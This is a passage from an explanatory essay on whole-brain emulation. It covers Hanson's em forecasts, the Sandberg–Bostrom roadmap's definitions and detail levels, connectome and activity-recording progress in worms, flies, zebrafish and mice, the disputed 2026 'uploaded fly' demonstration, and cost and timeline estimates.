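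An upload that joined a new trade could learn from its co-workers as a person does, and copies made afterwards would keep what it had learned. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. It can use notes from earlier tasks, but its developers have to train it again to make a lesson part of the network.

The point about office work comes from a footnote, where Hanson says janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers' because early uploads would lack good bodies. In another footnote, he says 1994 hardware might already have been good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer, though he thought the software was the difficulty.

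### Hanson on language models and the date of human-level AI

Hanson expected the software to take a very long time. In *The Age of Em* he reports asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson expected ems to arrive well before then. His estimate is somewhat earlier in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a collection of experts' answers, where he says that artificial general intelligence "probably won't be here until 2150". He bases this partly on his own experience. In 1983 he read about impressive AI demonstrations, gave up graduate study in physics and went to Silicon Valley, convinced that machines would soon outdo people at most kinds of thinking. He was wrong, and he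 says that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950.

The calculation based on the researchers' answers assumes that progress continues at the same pace and that each speciality has to advance separately. The second assumption did not hold for language models, because training on one large collection of text improved translation, summarising, question answering and programming together.

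Hanson discussed programs that learn from text in *Better Babblers*, a 2017 blog post. He described writing as knowing which words go together. At the lowest "order", a writer knows which word is likely to follow one other word. At the next, the writer knows which is likely to follow two, and so on. Low orders are easy to learn by counting. He called talk that relies mostly on them "babbling", and found plenty of it in polite conversation, TED talks and student essays. He thought machines would slowly get better at babbling. But experts also know things that depend on a deep structure of concepts, which he thought low-order correlations could not capture well.

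He was right that simple counting couldn't go far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples, and almost all longer sequences appear too rarely for counting to be useful. A program that predicts well from several pages of text must be doing something other than counting. Hanson accepted that machine learning could reach somewhat higher orders, given about ten million examples of each category, but he expected this to fall far short of human ability in many fields. One of his smaller predictions, that schools would have to work harder to stop students handing in machine-written essays, came true soon after the release of ChatGPT.

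The post also suggests a way to test for babbling. As a professor, Hanson sets exam questions where the answer that sounds right differs from the one that follows from the concepts, and he says most students get them wrong. Programming is a fair test of the same kind, because commands that merely tend to appear together rarely make a working program. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents. In October 2025 he thought they would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that programmers were contributing less and less of the code. His account suggests that the agents can do more than babble, but it is one person's impression, and 80,000 Hours asks whether 2026 might be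 another cycle of hype.

By 2023 Hanson no longer described the best systems as babblers. He wrote in Quillette that they seemed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, though he still thought them weak and far from having a big economic effect. He expected later AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because they would have to fit into jobs and social roles that people had shaped for themselves. In *AI Risk, Again*, posted in March 2023, he considered the claim that next-token predictors could match or exceed human performance with enough data and hardware. He didn't reject it, but answered that this wouldn't be enough for one system to improve itself suddenly and overpower the rest of the world, since it would also need great skill at designing and testing new kinds of AI. He also called the chatbots of the time especially unlike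 the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. That description fit the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits the coding agents that impressed Karpathy.

In the same post, Hanson still places the change to an economy dominated by AI "in the next few centuries", and says that either brain emulations or more alien forms of AI might bring it about. Nobody can show in 2026 that 2150 is wrong, but his main reason for choosing so late a date has become much weaker. He was relying on a history of demonstrations that led to little, and programmers now use language models in their daily work. The order he thought likely in 1994 also looks doubtful, because language models are already doing some of the jobs he gave to uploads, while the Allen Institute puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

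Hanson thinks ems could still be useful if other AI comes first. In the Quillette essay he suggests that ems may long remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks, and says this would ease many fears about AI, at least for people who share his view that ems are far more "human". Somebody would first have to make an em that runs cheaply enough to compete with language models, whose developers can use any design that works and need not reproduce a brain's.

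## How the 2008 roadmap separates emulation from simulation

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to narrow down how small the units in Hanson's argument must be. Hanson and Ralph Merkle attended the Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, along with specialists in brain scanning, computing and neuroscience. The roadmap begins with definitions because how much detail a copy needs depends on what it is supposed to reproduce.

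The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator, like the one in the payroll example, is a program that makes a modern computer carry out an old machine's instructions. Sandberg and Bostrom write that a simulation "mimics the outward results", whereas an emulation "mimics the internal causal dynamics (at some suitable level of description)". A system's internal causal dynamics are the way its current state and any input from outside produce its next state. An emulation must also behave like the original outwardly, though it may run at a different speed.

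### The definition in symbols

In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction into mathematics. The original system follows two rules, of the same form as those for a single brain unit in Hanson's argument:

- *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))
- *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, *I* is the input and *O* is the output. The model has a state *X* and rules of its own:

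- *X*(*t*+1) = *F*(*I*, *X*(*t*))
- *O*(*t*) = *G*(*X*(*t*))

The model simulates the original if, when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if *F* = *f* "up to a bijective transformation", which means that some one-for-one relabeling of the model's states would turn *F* into *f*. This requirement excludes models whose outputs are correct only because of a convenient choice of *G*.

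The footnote also requires that |*x*(*t*) − *X*(*t*)| < ε₁, meaning the model's state must stay close to the original's at every step. This is much stricter than requiring similar outward results. A language model's internal numbers don't correspond to the states of anybody's neurons, so it wouldn't qualify even as a simulation of a writer. The condition also nearly removes the distinction it is meant to support, because only the tolerances then separate a simulation from an emulation. If the two states match exactly after every possible series of inputs, then *F* and *f* must agree on every state the system can reach, and the simulation is already an emulation.

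Later writers have dropped the extra condition. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 framework but require a simulation only to match outputs. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people for possible revival, likewise treats a simulated system as a "black box", known only by its inputs and outputs. Both describe imitation in the sense used here, and both are closer to the roadmap's main text than to its footnote. Sandberg and Bostrom also call a model a simulation if it has only some of the relevant properties of the original. By that usage, a model of a fly's brain that left out hormones would be a simulation even if everything it included worked exactly as in the fly.

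### A machine with two states

A small machine illustrates the definition. It receives 0s and 1s one at a time and, after each one, outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs only two states, "odd" and "even", and starts in "even". The rule *f* switches the state when the input is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the input is 0. The rule *g* outputs the current state.

An engineer builds a copy out of a lamp that can be green or red. The lamp starts green and changes colour when it receives a 1, but not a 0. The copy prints "even" when the lamp is green and "odd" when it is red. If we relabel green as "even" and red as "odd", *F* is the same rule as *f*, so the lamp is an emulation of the original regardless of what either is made of.

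A second engineer doesn't bother with states. She writes down every series of up to three inputs, with the right answer for each.

| Number of inputs | Answer "odd" | Answer "even" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 01, 10 | 00, 11 |
| 3 | 001, 010, 100, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |

The table has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries. For the first three inputs, someone who sees only the answers couldn't distinguish a program that looks them up from the original machine. At the fourth input, the program has nothing to look up. The engineer could add the sixteen series of length four, but then the program would fail at the fifth input, and a table for twenty inputs would need more than two million entries.

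The table isn't an emulation even during the first three inputs. The program has to store the whole series, so it is in different states after 01 and 10, while the original is in "odd" both times. Counting the state before any input, the program has fifteen states, which can't be paired one for one with the original's two.

Unlike the table, a program that counted the 1s and checked after each input whether the total was odd would keep answering correctly for as long as it had room to store the total. But its states are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so under the strict definition it isn't an emulation either. Philosophers of cognitive science would call it weakly but not strongly equivalent to the original, because it gets the same answers by a different procedure. Good performance in new situations is therefore some evidence of a shared mechanism, but it isn't proof.

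The counter fails only because the relabelling has to be one for one. If several states of the model could stand for one state of the original, an engineer could label every odd total "odd" and every even total "even", and the counter would pass. The strict rule is awkward in practice because real emulators usually store some extra information of their own. Their makers have to decide which states matter before applying the test, and the phrase "at some suitable level of description" doesn't specify how.

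### Chaos and noise

The two-state machine never makes a mistake, so it is reasonable to demand an exact match, but a brain may be chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two copies that began almost alike behave quite differently, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of just three neurons can be chaotic. Suppose an emulation of Anna starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every hundredth of a second. After twenty doublings, a fifth of a second later, the error is as large as the signal. No measurement of a starting state is perfect, so under the strict definition nothing could simulate a chaotic brain for long.

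They therefore suggest a weaker standard: the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The result would be "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". Hanson likewise asked only for the same general behaviour. But this standard makes success harder to check, because testers would need to know the range of replies Anna might have written to her cousin, and she wrote only one. The comparison with noise also applies only to random errors, not to a shared bias like the one that could give Moravec's patient a seizure.

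The definition also requires the model to start in nearly the right state, and a scan of dead tissue can't record which neurons were firing. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to lose little beyond its memories of the time just before the scan. They cite people who nearly drowned in cold water and whose brain activity stopped for a while, but who recovered with their identity intact. These cases suggest that the lasting structure of a brain is enough to restart it. But the survivors kept all of that structure, including its molecular detail, while a scan would record only what the microscope can detect.

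### From a parts list to a person

There are many possible degrees of success between a good scan and a revived person, and Sandberg and Bostrom arrange them in a list.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's objects at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution, three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
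| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for each object in the brain |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model that produces basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4. Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
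| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a human job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

The first three entries, 1a to 2, are only materials for an emulation. The generic human brain that Schons expects to see first would meet criterion 4 at best. Criterion 5 requires the emulation's activity to be more like the original brain's than like any other brain's, which is less demanding than it sounds. A rather poor copy of Anna might pass this comparison if it resembled her slightly more than it resembled her sister, though it would still need most of her memories to meet the criterion.

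Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on criteria 1 to 5. They call the remaining three poorly understood, and say it isn't obvious how they relate to one another or how far they follow from criteria 4 and 5. *Biostasis* describes a dispute that bears on 6b. Some people think it would be enough to reproduce the inputs and outputs of all of a brain's relevant components. Others think the components must physically act on one another as they do in living tissue, which might require special hardware. The footnote's definition can't settle this because it only compares the rules by which states change.

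### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap adapts a scale of detail proposed by John Fiala, a workshop participant. The scale runs from level 1, where a model consists of a few large information-processing modules, to level 11, where it includes quantum effects inside molecules. For most levels, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much storage and computing power a model of a human brain would need, and when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to run it at natural speed. They gave two dates for each of these levels. The earlier date assumes that prices fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later one uses the trend for ordinary computers.

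| Level | What the model keeps track of | Storage in terabytes | Calculations per second | Affordable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of single neurons and the changing state of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in the parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
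| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 10 | The positions and movements of single molecules | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. Fiala argued that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would require at least level 4, and others thought it would require level 5.

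Moving from level 4 to level 5 increases storage by only a quarter but the number of calculations ten thousandfold. At level 5 the model divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, each of which takes about 1,000 calculations to update, 10,000 times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures debatable, and the figures forecast only what hardware will cost, not when anyone will know what to run on it. The roadmap estimates that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. It lists computing power as one of the most likely obstacles, although Zanichelli and colleagues now think that memory and the connections between chips are tighter limits.

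For levels 4 to 6, the workshop agreed that a scanner would have to distinguish blocks of tissue measuring 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less, too thin to trace in a much coarser image. A human brain of 1.4 litres contains roughly 10²¹ such blocks. At one byte per block, the raw images would take up about 100,000 times as much storage as the level 5 model made from them. The software that interprets the images would therefore have to select the small fraction of the data to keep and discard nearly all the rest.

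### Scale separation

All this assumes that a model can safely leave out details below its chosen level. Sandberg and Bostrom call the required property scale separation, which holds when events at a fine scale affect the coarser scale only in ways that a simpler summary can capture. Computers are designed to have it, so an emulator can work with 1s and 0s without representing the voltages behind them. Turbulent water doesn't have it, because large eddies break up into smaller ones that affect the large ones in turn, with no gap between scales where a modeller could stop.

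If brains were like turbulent water, there would be no *f* to copy at the coarser level. Two brains in the same state *x* could receive the same input and end up in importantly different states because of details that *x* leaves out. The modeller would have to add those details, then the finer ones on which they depend, and so on down to single molecules. At that level the model needs 10⁴³ calculations a second, and nobody knows how to record the position of every molecule in a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that proof that brains work this way would show that whole-brain emulation is infeasible. Models of particular circuits might still be useful for research, but they would not reproduce the causal structure of the whole brain.

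Scale separation can hold even if small events have large effects. The roadmap mentions experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, and perhaps a few molecules can change what a neuron does. If a stray molecule determines which of two polite phrases Anna writes, the model can use a random number in place of the molecule, and the emulation will still write as she does. This substitution doesn't work if the fine details carry information. If Anna's memory of the quarrel depended on how the molecules inside her synapses were arranged, and the model recorded only the strength of each synapse, no random number could restore the missing information.

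Sandberg and Bostrom think a separation is most likely at places such as the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals and strengths change might replace the chemistry, or the step from individual molecules to their concentrations. They doubt that whole columns of neurons could serve as the smallest units. To find where a separation occurs, they suggest building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain, then simplifying it until its behaviour changes. This would show which details the model can do without. The result would apply to the brain only if the original model was accurate, so they also want modellers to compare each version with real tissue.

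Neuroscientists still don't agree where the cut-off lies. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. Yet most also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the type and location of at least some individual molecules. These answers are compatible, since a synapse's strength depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40 per cent that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to emulate it successfully. Only about one in fourteen of the general neuroscientists and one in eight of the memory specialists replied to the invitation, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

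### Doing a human job without a copied brain

Criterion 6a requires the emulation to be accepted in some social role, for example by doing all the tasks of a normally human job. The criterion doesn't mention scans or neurons. In the limiting case, the emulation would pass what Sandberg and Bostrom call a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original can't tell whether she or the emulation is answering. Moravec's mimic passes almost the same test on the telephone.

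A system can meet criterion 6a, which requires it to fill a particular social role, without meeting any of the earlier criteria, even though 6a comes near the end of the list. Automatic telephone exchanges took over the job of switchboard operators, and building them didn't require examining an operator's brain. A language model trained on Anna's letters might likewise fool the people who write to her. Its developers would have no inventory of brain parts, scan or database, so it would fail 1a, 1b and 2. It has no simulated neurons whose activity could resemble that of a sleeping brain or of Anna's in particular, so it would fail 3 and 5. Criterion 4 is partly about behaviour, but it requires the full human range of behaviour and learning, and a correspondent needs very little of that.

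Each of the later criteria in the table describes what "the emulation" does, so Sandberg and Bostrom could fairly answer that 6a applies only to something already made from a brain. On that reading, meeting 6a doesn't show that a system is an emulation. Failing it doesn't rule that out either, because an emulation of Anna that ran at a thousandth of natural speed could meet criterion 5 and still be unable to hold a job.

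Some people use 6a as the definition of whole-brain emulation. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, did so when he interviewed the neuroscientist Randal Koene about the roadmap, to leave out questions of consciousness and personal identity. This is reasonable for studying economic effects, many of which require only that a worker be cheap to copy. Taken literally, though, the definition would count any language model that could do all of a contract lawyer's work as a whole-brain emulation.

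### Koene's black boxes

Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and took part in the Oxford workshop, but he told Muehlhauser that the report wasn't really a roadmap because it contained no concrete plan. He objected that it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address system identification. System identification means working out the rules of an unknown system from its inputs and outputs, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't supply those rules.

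The two-state machine shows why this can be hard and when it is easy. Suppose an engineer has a sealed box that gives the fourteen answers in the table. If she knows nothing else about it, she can't tell whether it holds the original machine or the table, and however many answers she collects, some other mechanism will fit them too. But if she knows that the box has only two states, she needs only the answers for sequences of one and two inputs. Those answers show that a 1 switches the box between "even" and "odd" and a 0 leaves its state unchanged, which fully specifies *f*.

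Koene's plan follows the same logic. He would divide the brain into boxes small enough to identify, record what goes in and out of each one in living tissue, and fit a model to the recordings. His example is Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Berger's models describe how a piece of tissue turns incoming pulses into outgoing ones, and Koene thinks the timing and pattern of pulses will often be enough detail. His "hunch" is that researchers will collect most data at one level and more detailed data in some places. They would also have to choose which signals count. With a computer chip the choice is easy, since the voltages matter and the heat doesn't, but nobody yet has a complete list of the signals that matter in the brain.

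Sandberg and Bostrom think it is unlikely that an emulation could be made from a lifetime's recordings of what someone experienced and did. They estimate that such recordings would hold less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, scattered among 10²² possible connections between pairs of neurons. If the wiring followed no pattern, specifying which connections exist would take about 28 bits per synapse, or in total about fourteen times as much information as the recordings could hold. Human brains share much of their wiring, so a program that started with a general model of the brain would need less, but it would still have to learn the rest from largely repetitive recordings.

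Koene's criticism is a little unfair to the roadmap, which lists deducing function from scans as a milestone. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating a model's settings from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting scans. They report that some synapses are silent, so they don't respond until stimulation has activated them, but look just like working ones under an electron microscope. They also cite modellers who found that several different combinations of ion channels could produce the same activity in a neuron model. They saw the problem clearly, but hoped to solve it mainly with better images and better ways of interpreting them.

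Later work has moved towards Koene's view that recordings from living brains are needed. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, and they add that passively recording neurons often isn't enough to determine a model's settings. They want researchers to switch chosen cells on and off and measure how the others respond, much as the engineer chooses which digits to feed into the box.

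## How far brain emulation has got, and models fitted to recorded brain activity

By October 2026 nobody had emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even the worm *C. elegans*, whose connectome researchers published forty years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. They conclude that data is the main shortage. Computers can already run simple models of small brains, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes putting a fruit fly's network of 166,700 neurons on one programmable chip. But modellers lack the measurements needed to make each neuron behave correctly.

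The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with others from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Single cells recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About half | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | 70 to 80 per cent | Some eye-movement signals, holding position in a current |
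| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Roughly the upper third of the brain | Responses to sugar and to dust |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of more than 400 | Up to a million, about 1 per cent | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of more than a million, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny areas, in patients | A simplified network with guessed wiring |

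The recordings are also slow and short. Most come from calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein glows when a neuron is active. Cameras typically take 1 to 30 images a second, but some fly neurons can fire more than 200 times a second. A session lasts minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still.

### Why the worm is unfinished

Researchers have long failed to emulate a worm's 300 neurons, and critics of emulation often ask why anyone should then expect a digital human. Part of the difficulty is specific to worms. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second while its body coils, so software loses track of which cell is which. Most of its neurons also seem to signal in graded amounts rather than pulses.

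The other difficulties are more worrying for emulation in general. The 1986 connectome combined images from several worms, and later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Modellers who combine one worm's wiring with another's activity may therefore be fitting a circuit that no worm ever had.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring. Much of the discrepancy came from signalling outside the synapses, including by neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect cells the sending neuron isn't directly connected to. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

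The most complete worm model they describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It has 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical much as a worm does. Its makers adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings from real worms. Other synapse settings might have matched equally well, so the match is weak evidence that the model's settings are the same as a real worm's.

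### The wiring of a fly's response to sugar

The Berkeley fruit fly model mentioned earlier, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. It is a better test of what wiring can do because they fitted almost none of its parameters. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how few assumptions they made about the neurons and synapses.

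Each neuron is a single point with one voltage. Incoming pulses raise or lower the voltage, which otherwise leaks back towards a resting level. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Every neuron has the same resting level, threshold, rate of leakage and signal delay. The effect of a pulse from neuron *j* on neuron *i* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = *k* × *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome, and *s*ⱼ is +1 if *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. The modellers took each sign from the neurotransmitter the cell probably releases, which software had inferred from the microscope images. The constant *k* is the same throughout the brain, and they chose it by trial and error.

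Suppose the firing threshold is 7 millivolts above rest and each synapse contributes 0.25 millivolts. A pulse through 30 synapses adds 7.5 millivolts, so the receiving neuron fires. A pulse through ten synapses adds 2.5, so three must arrive close together, before the voltage leaks away, to make the neuron fire. A pulse from an inhibitory neighbour with ten synapses subtracts 2.5.

In the sugar test, Shiu's team followed the activity as far as the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They ran a similar test with touch neurons on the antennae, which set off grooming in a living fly. The model predicted which neurons between the sensory and motor neurons would respond, and which would trigger feeding if activated directly. The team tested such predictions by activating neurons in living flies with light and observing their behaviour, and many of the predictions held.

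This is impressive because *k* is a single number. Adjusting it can make the whole brain more or less excitable, but it can't determine which few of 140,000 neurons respond to sugar. That information had to come from the wiring and the signs.

The tests were narrow, though, because each began with a quiet brain and one strong stimulus. A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to sugar, but the model has no hunger, no hormones and no way to learn. The fly is also a favourable case. Mineault points out that fly brains are wired much alike and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A similar model of a mouse might do much worse even with a perfect connectome.

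### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. An image of a fly's brain flickers beside it. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team, which included Shiu, joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that other researchers had built. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It turns that activity into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom". Controllers trained to imitate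 real flies then move the legs for the next 15 milliseconds. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and says that the simulated visual activity had little effect on what the fly did.

Since the body could already walk and groom, the video is poor evidence about the brain. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, adds that the body's controllers could produce fly-like behaviour even from random signals. The foundation wants researchers to compare the activity inside the model with that of a living fly.

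As a simple control, Eon could have shuffled the connections in the brain model, left everything else alone and filmed the result. If the shuffled fly still found the banana and cleaned itself at the right times, the real wiring would have contributed nothing visible. This criticism applies to the video but not to Shiu's earlier results, because those were predictions about particular neurons. Shiu co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report and, according to the disclosure in its online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, owns equity in Eon.

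Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay answers that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and any model that uses some real anatomy would be one too. The word "upload" would no longer distinguish a copied fly from a program with some fly wiring in it.

Better maps may fill one of the gaps. Eon's brain model lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where circuits turn commands into coordinated leg movements. A newer connectome of a male fly includes it. The Transmitter's *Local circuits loops within body control fly behavior* describes another map, published in Nature in June 2026, that traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. Modellers can now try to simulate the whole path from the senses to the muscles.

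The male connectome also inspired a series of stunts. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers had it play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault looked for the code behind such demonstrations and found that most did not complete the path from sensation to movement. One virtual fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its maker said that it had been overtrained on a single track and failed on others. Some projects add a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, which Mineault thinks makes the fly's wiring irrelevant.

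### Networks that predict neurons

Some researchers train a network to predict what recorded neurons will do next, without mapping how they are wired, much as developers pretrain a language model on text. Like a language model, the trained network is an imitation, but it imitates the activity of tens of thousands of neurons rather than only what people write.

The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) is a public test of this approach. In 2025 researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google released two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva, recorded about once a second. The fish's head was fixed, but its attempts to swim changed the moving patterns it saw. The recording covered nine experimental conditions, including flashes of light and drifting stripes. Immer and colleagues trained a network on about 70 per cent of the recording,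 taken from eight of the conditions, and tested it on the remaining parts and on the ninth condition.

In the ninth condition, the network predicted the next step better than later ones. This is a case of distribution shift, in which a model is used in situations that differ from those it was trained on. Training first on two other fish did not help, though one failed attempt is weak evidence that such transfer is impossible. Some errors were unavoidable because the network received only past brain activity. It had no information about what the fish was seeing, so it could not anticipate an unexpected flash.

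Simeon and colleagues trained similar networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks' predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. With one type of network, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. On that trend, predicting 180 time steps (roughly two minutes of activity) instead of 20 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. This assumes the trend holds for about five more doublings, which nobody has checked.

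The most encouraging results come from the mouse. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a foundation model of the mouse visual cortex, a large network trained on broad data and adapted to particular uses. They trained it on recordings of many neurons in several mice watching natural videos. With little further training, it could predict the responses of neurons in a new mouse. It also predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training, such as moving dots and noise patterns. The team could use what the model had learned about each neuron's responses to predict the neuron's anatomical type, some features of its dendrites and something about its connections.

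So recorded activity contains information about mechanism, and a network trained only to predict responses can learn some of it. But predicting a neuron's type falls far short of recovering the circuit. The artificial network's layers don't correspond to particular cells in the mouse, and an engineer couldn't use them to work out which neuron excites which.

### What wiring and recordings each leave open

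Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A may excite B, or a third neuron, C, may excite both, with a longer delay to B. If nobody has recorded C, the two circuits can produce identical recordings, and a network trained on those recordings will predict B equally well in either case. A researcher can tell the circuits apart by activating A alone, because B will respond only if A excites it. The difference would also matter to anyone using the model to predict what happens if A dies.

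Slow recording makes this worse. A signal crosses a synapse in a few thousandths of a second, so in a recording with one image a second, A and B appear to fire together and we can't tell which fired first.

A connectome might show 30 synapses from A to B and none from C, which would make the first circuit much more likely. But it wouldn't show how strong those synapses are. If each adds 0.25 millivolts, as in the earlier illustration, a pulse from A makes B fire, but if each adds 0.1, the total is only 3 millivolts and B doesn't fire. The connectome also omits the delays, most of the cell's electrical properties and the effects of neuropeptides. Shiu's model dealt with these unknowns by assuming that all neurons are alike, which was evidently close enough for a few feeding and grooming circuits.

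Researchers can sometimes fill in the missing values by training a model of a circuit to perform the circuit's function. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained the unknown values so that it could detect motion. Its activity then agreed with recordings from dozens of experiments. This is good evidence that wiring and a known task can together supply much of the information that would otherwise come from recordings. The method depends on knowing the task, however. Motion detection is easy to specify, but nobody could specify a task that would set the values for the synapses storing Anna's memory of the quarrel.

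The obvious remedy is to collect wiring and activity data from the same animal. The ZAPBench team has also scanned its fish with an electron microscope, and Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. Researchers will then be able to test whether knowing the wiring improves predictions of that fish's activity. For the worm, Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to stimulate cells systematically and work out how every neuron responds to its inputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

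### Costs and dates

Mapping the brain's wiring has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

Most of the cost has been paying people to correct the software's tracing errors. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that these corrections would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the images. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says reduces the human work about eightyfold. If that holds for a whole brain, the corrections would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million. This makes his estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for a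 first mouse connectome look reasonable.

Recording is much further behind. Schons assumes that a full recording needs 200 measurements a second from each neuron, or 14 billion a second for a mouse. The largest recordings he describes measure a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second, so a full mouse recording would need 700 times as many. Large brains are also harder to record optically because light penetrates only a little way into them.

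Schons thinks an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, could arrive in three to eight years if someone spends around $100 million. He bases this on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technical trends. If it succeeds, he suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Eon is far more optimistic and wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, a report in The Verge.

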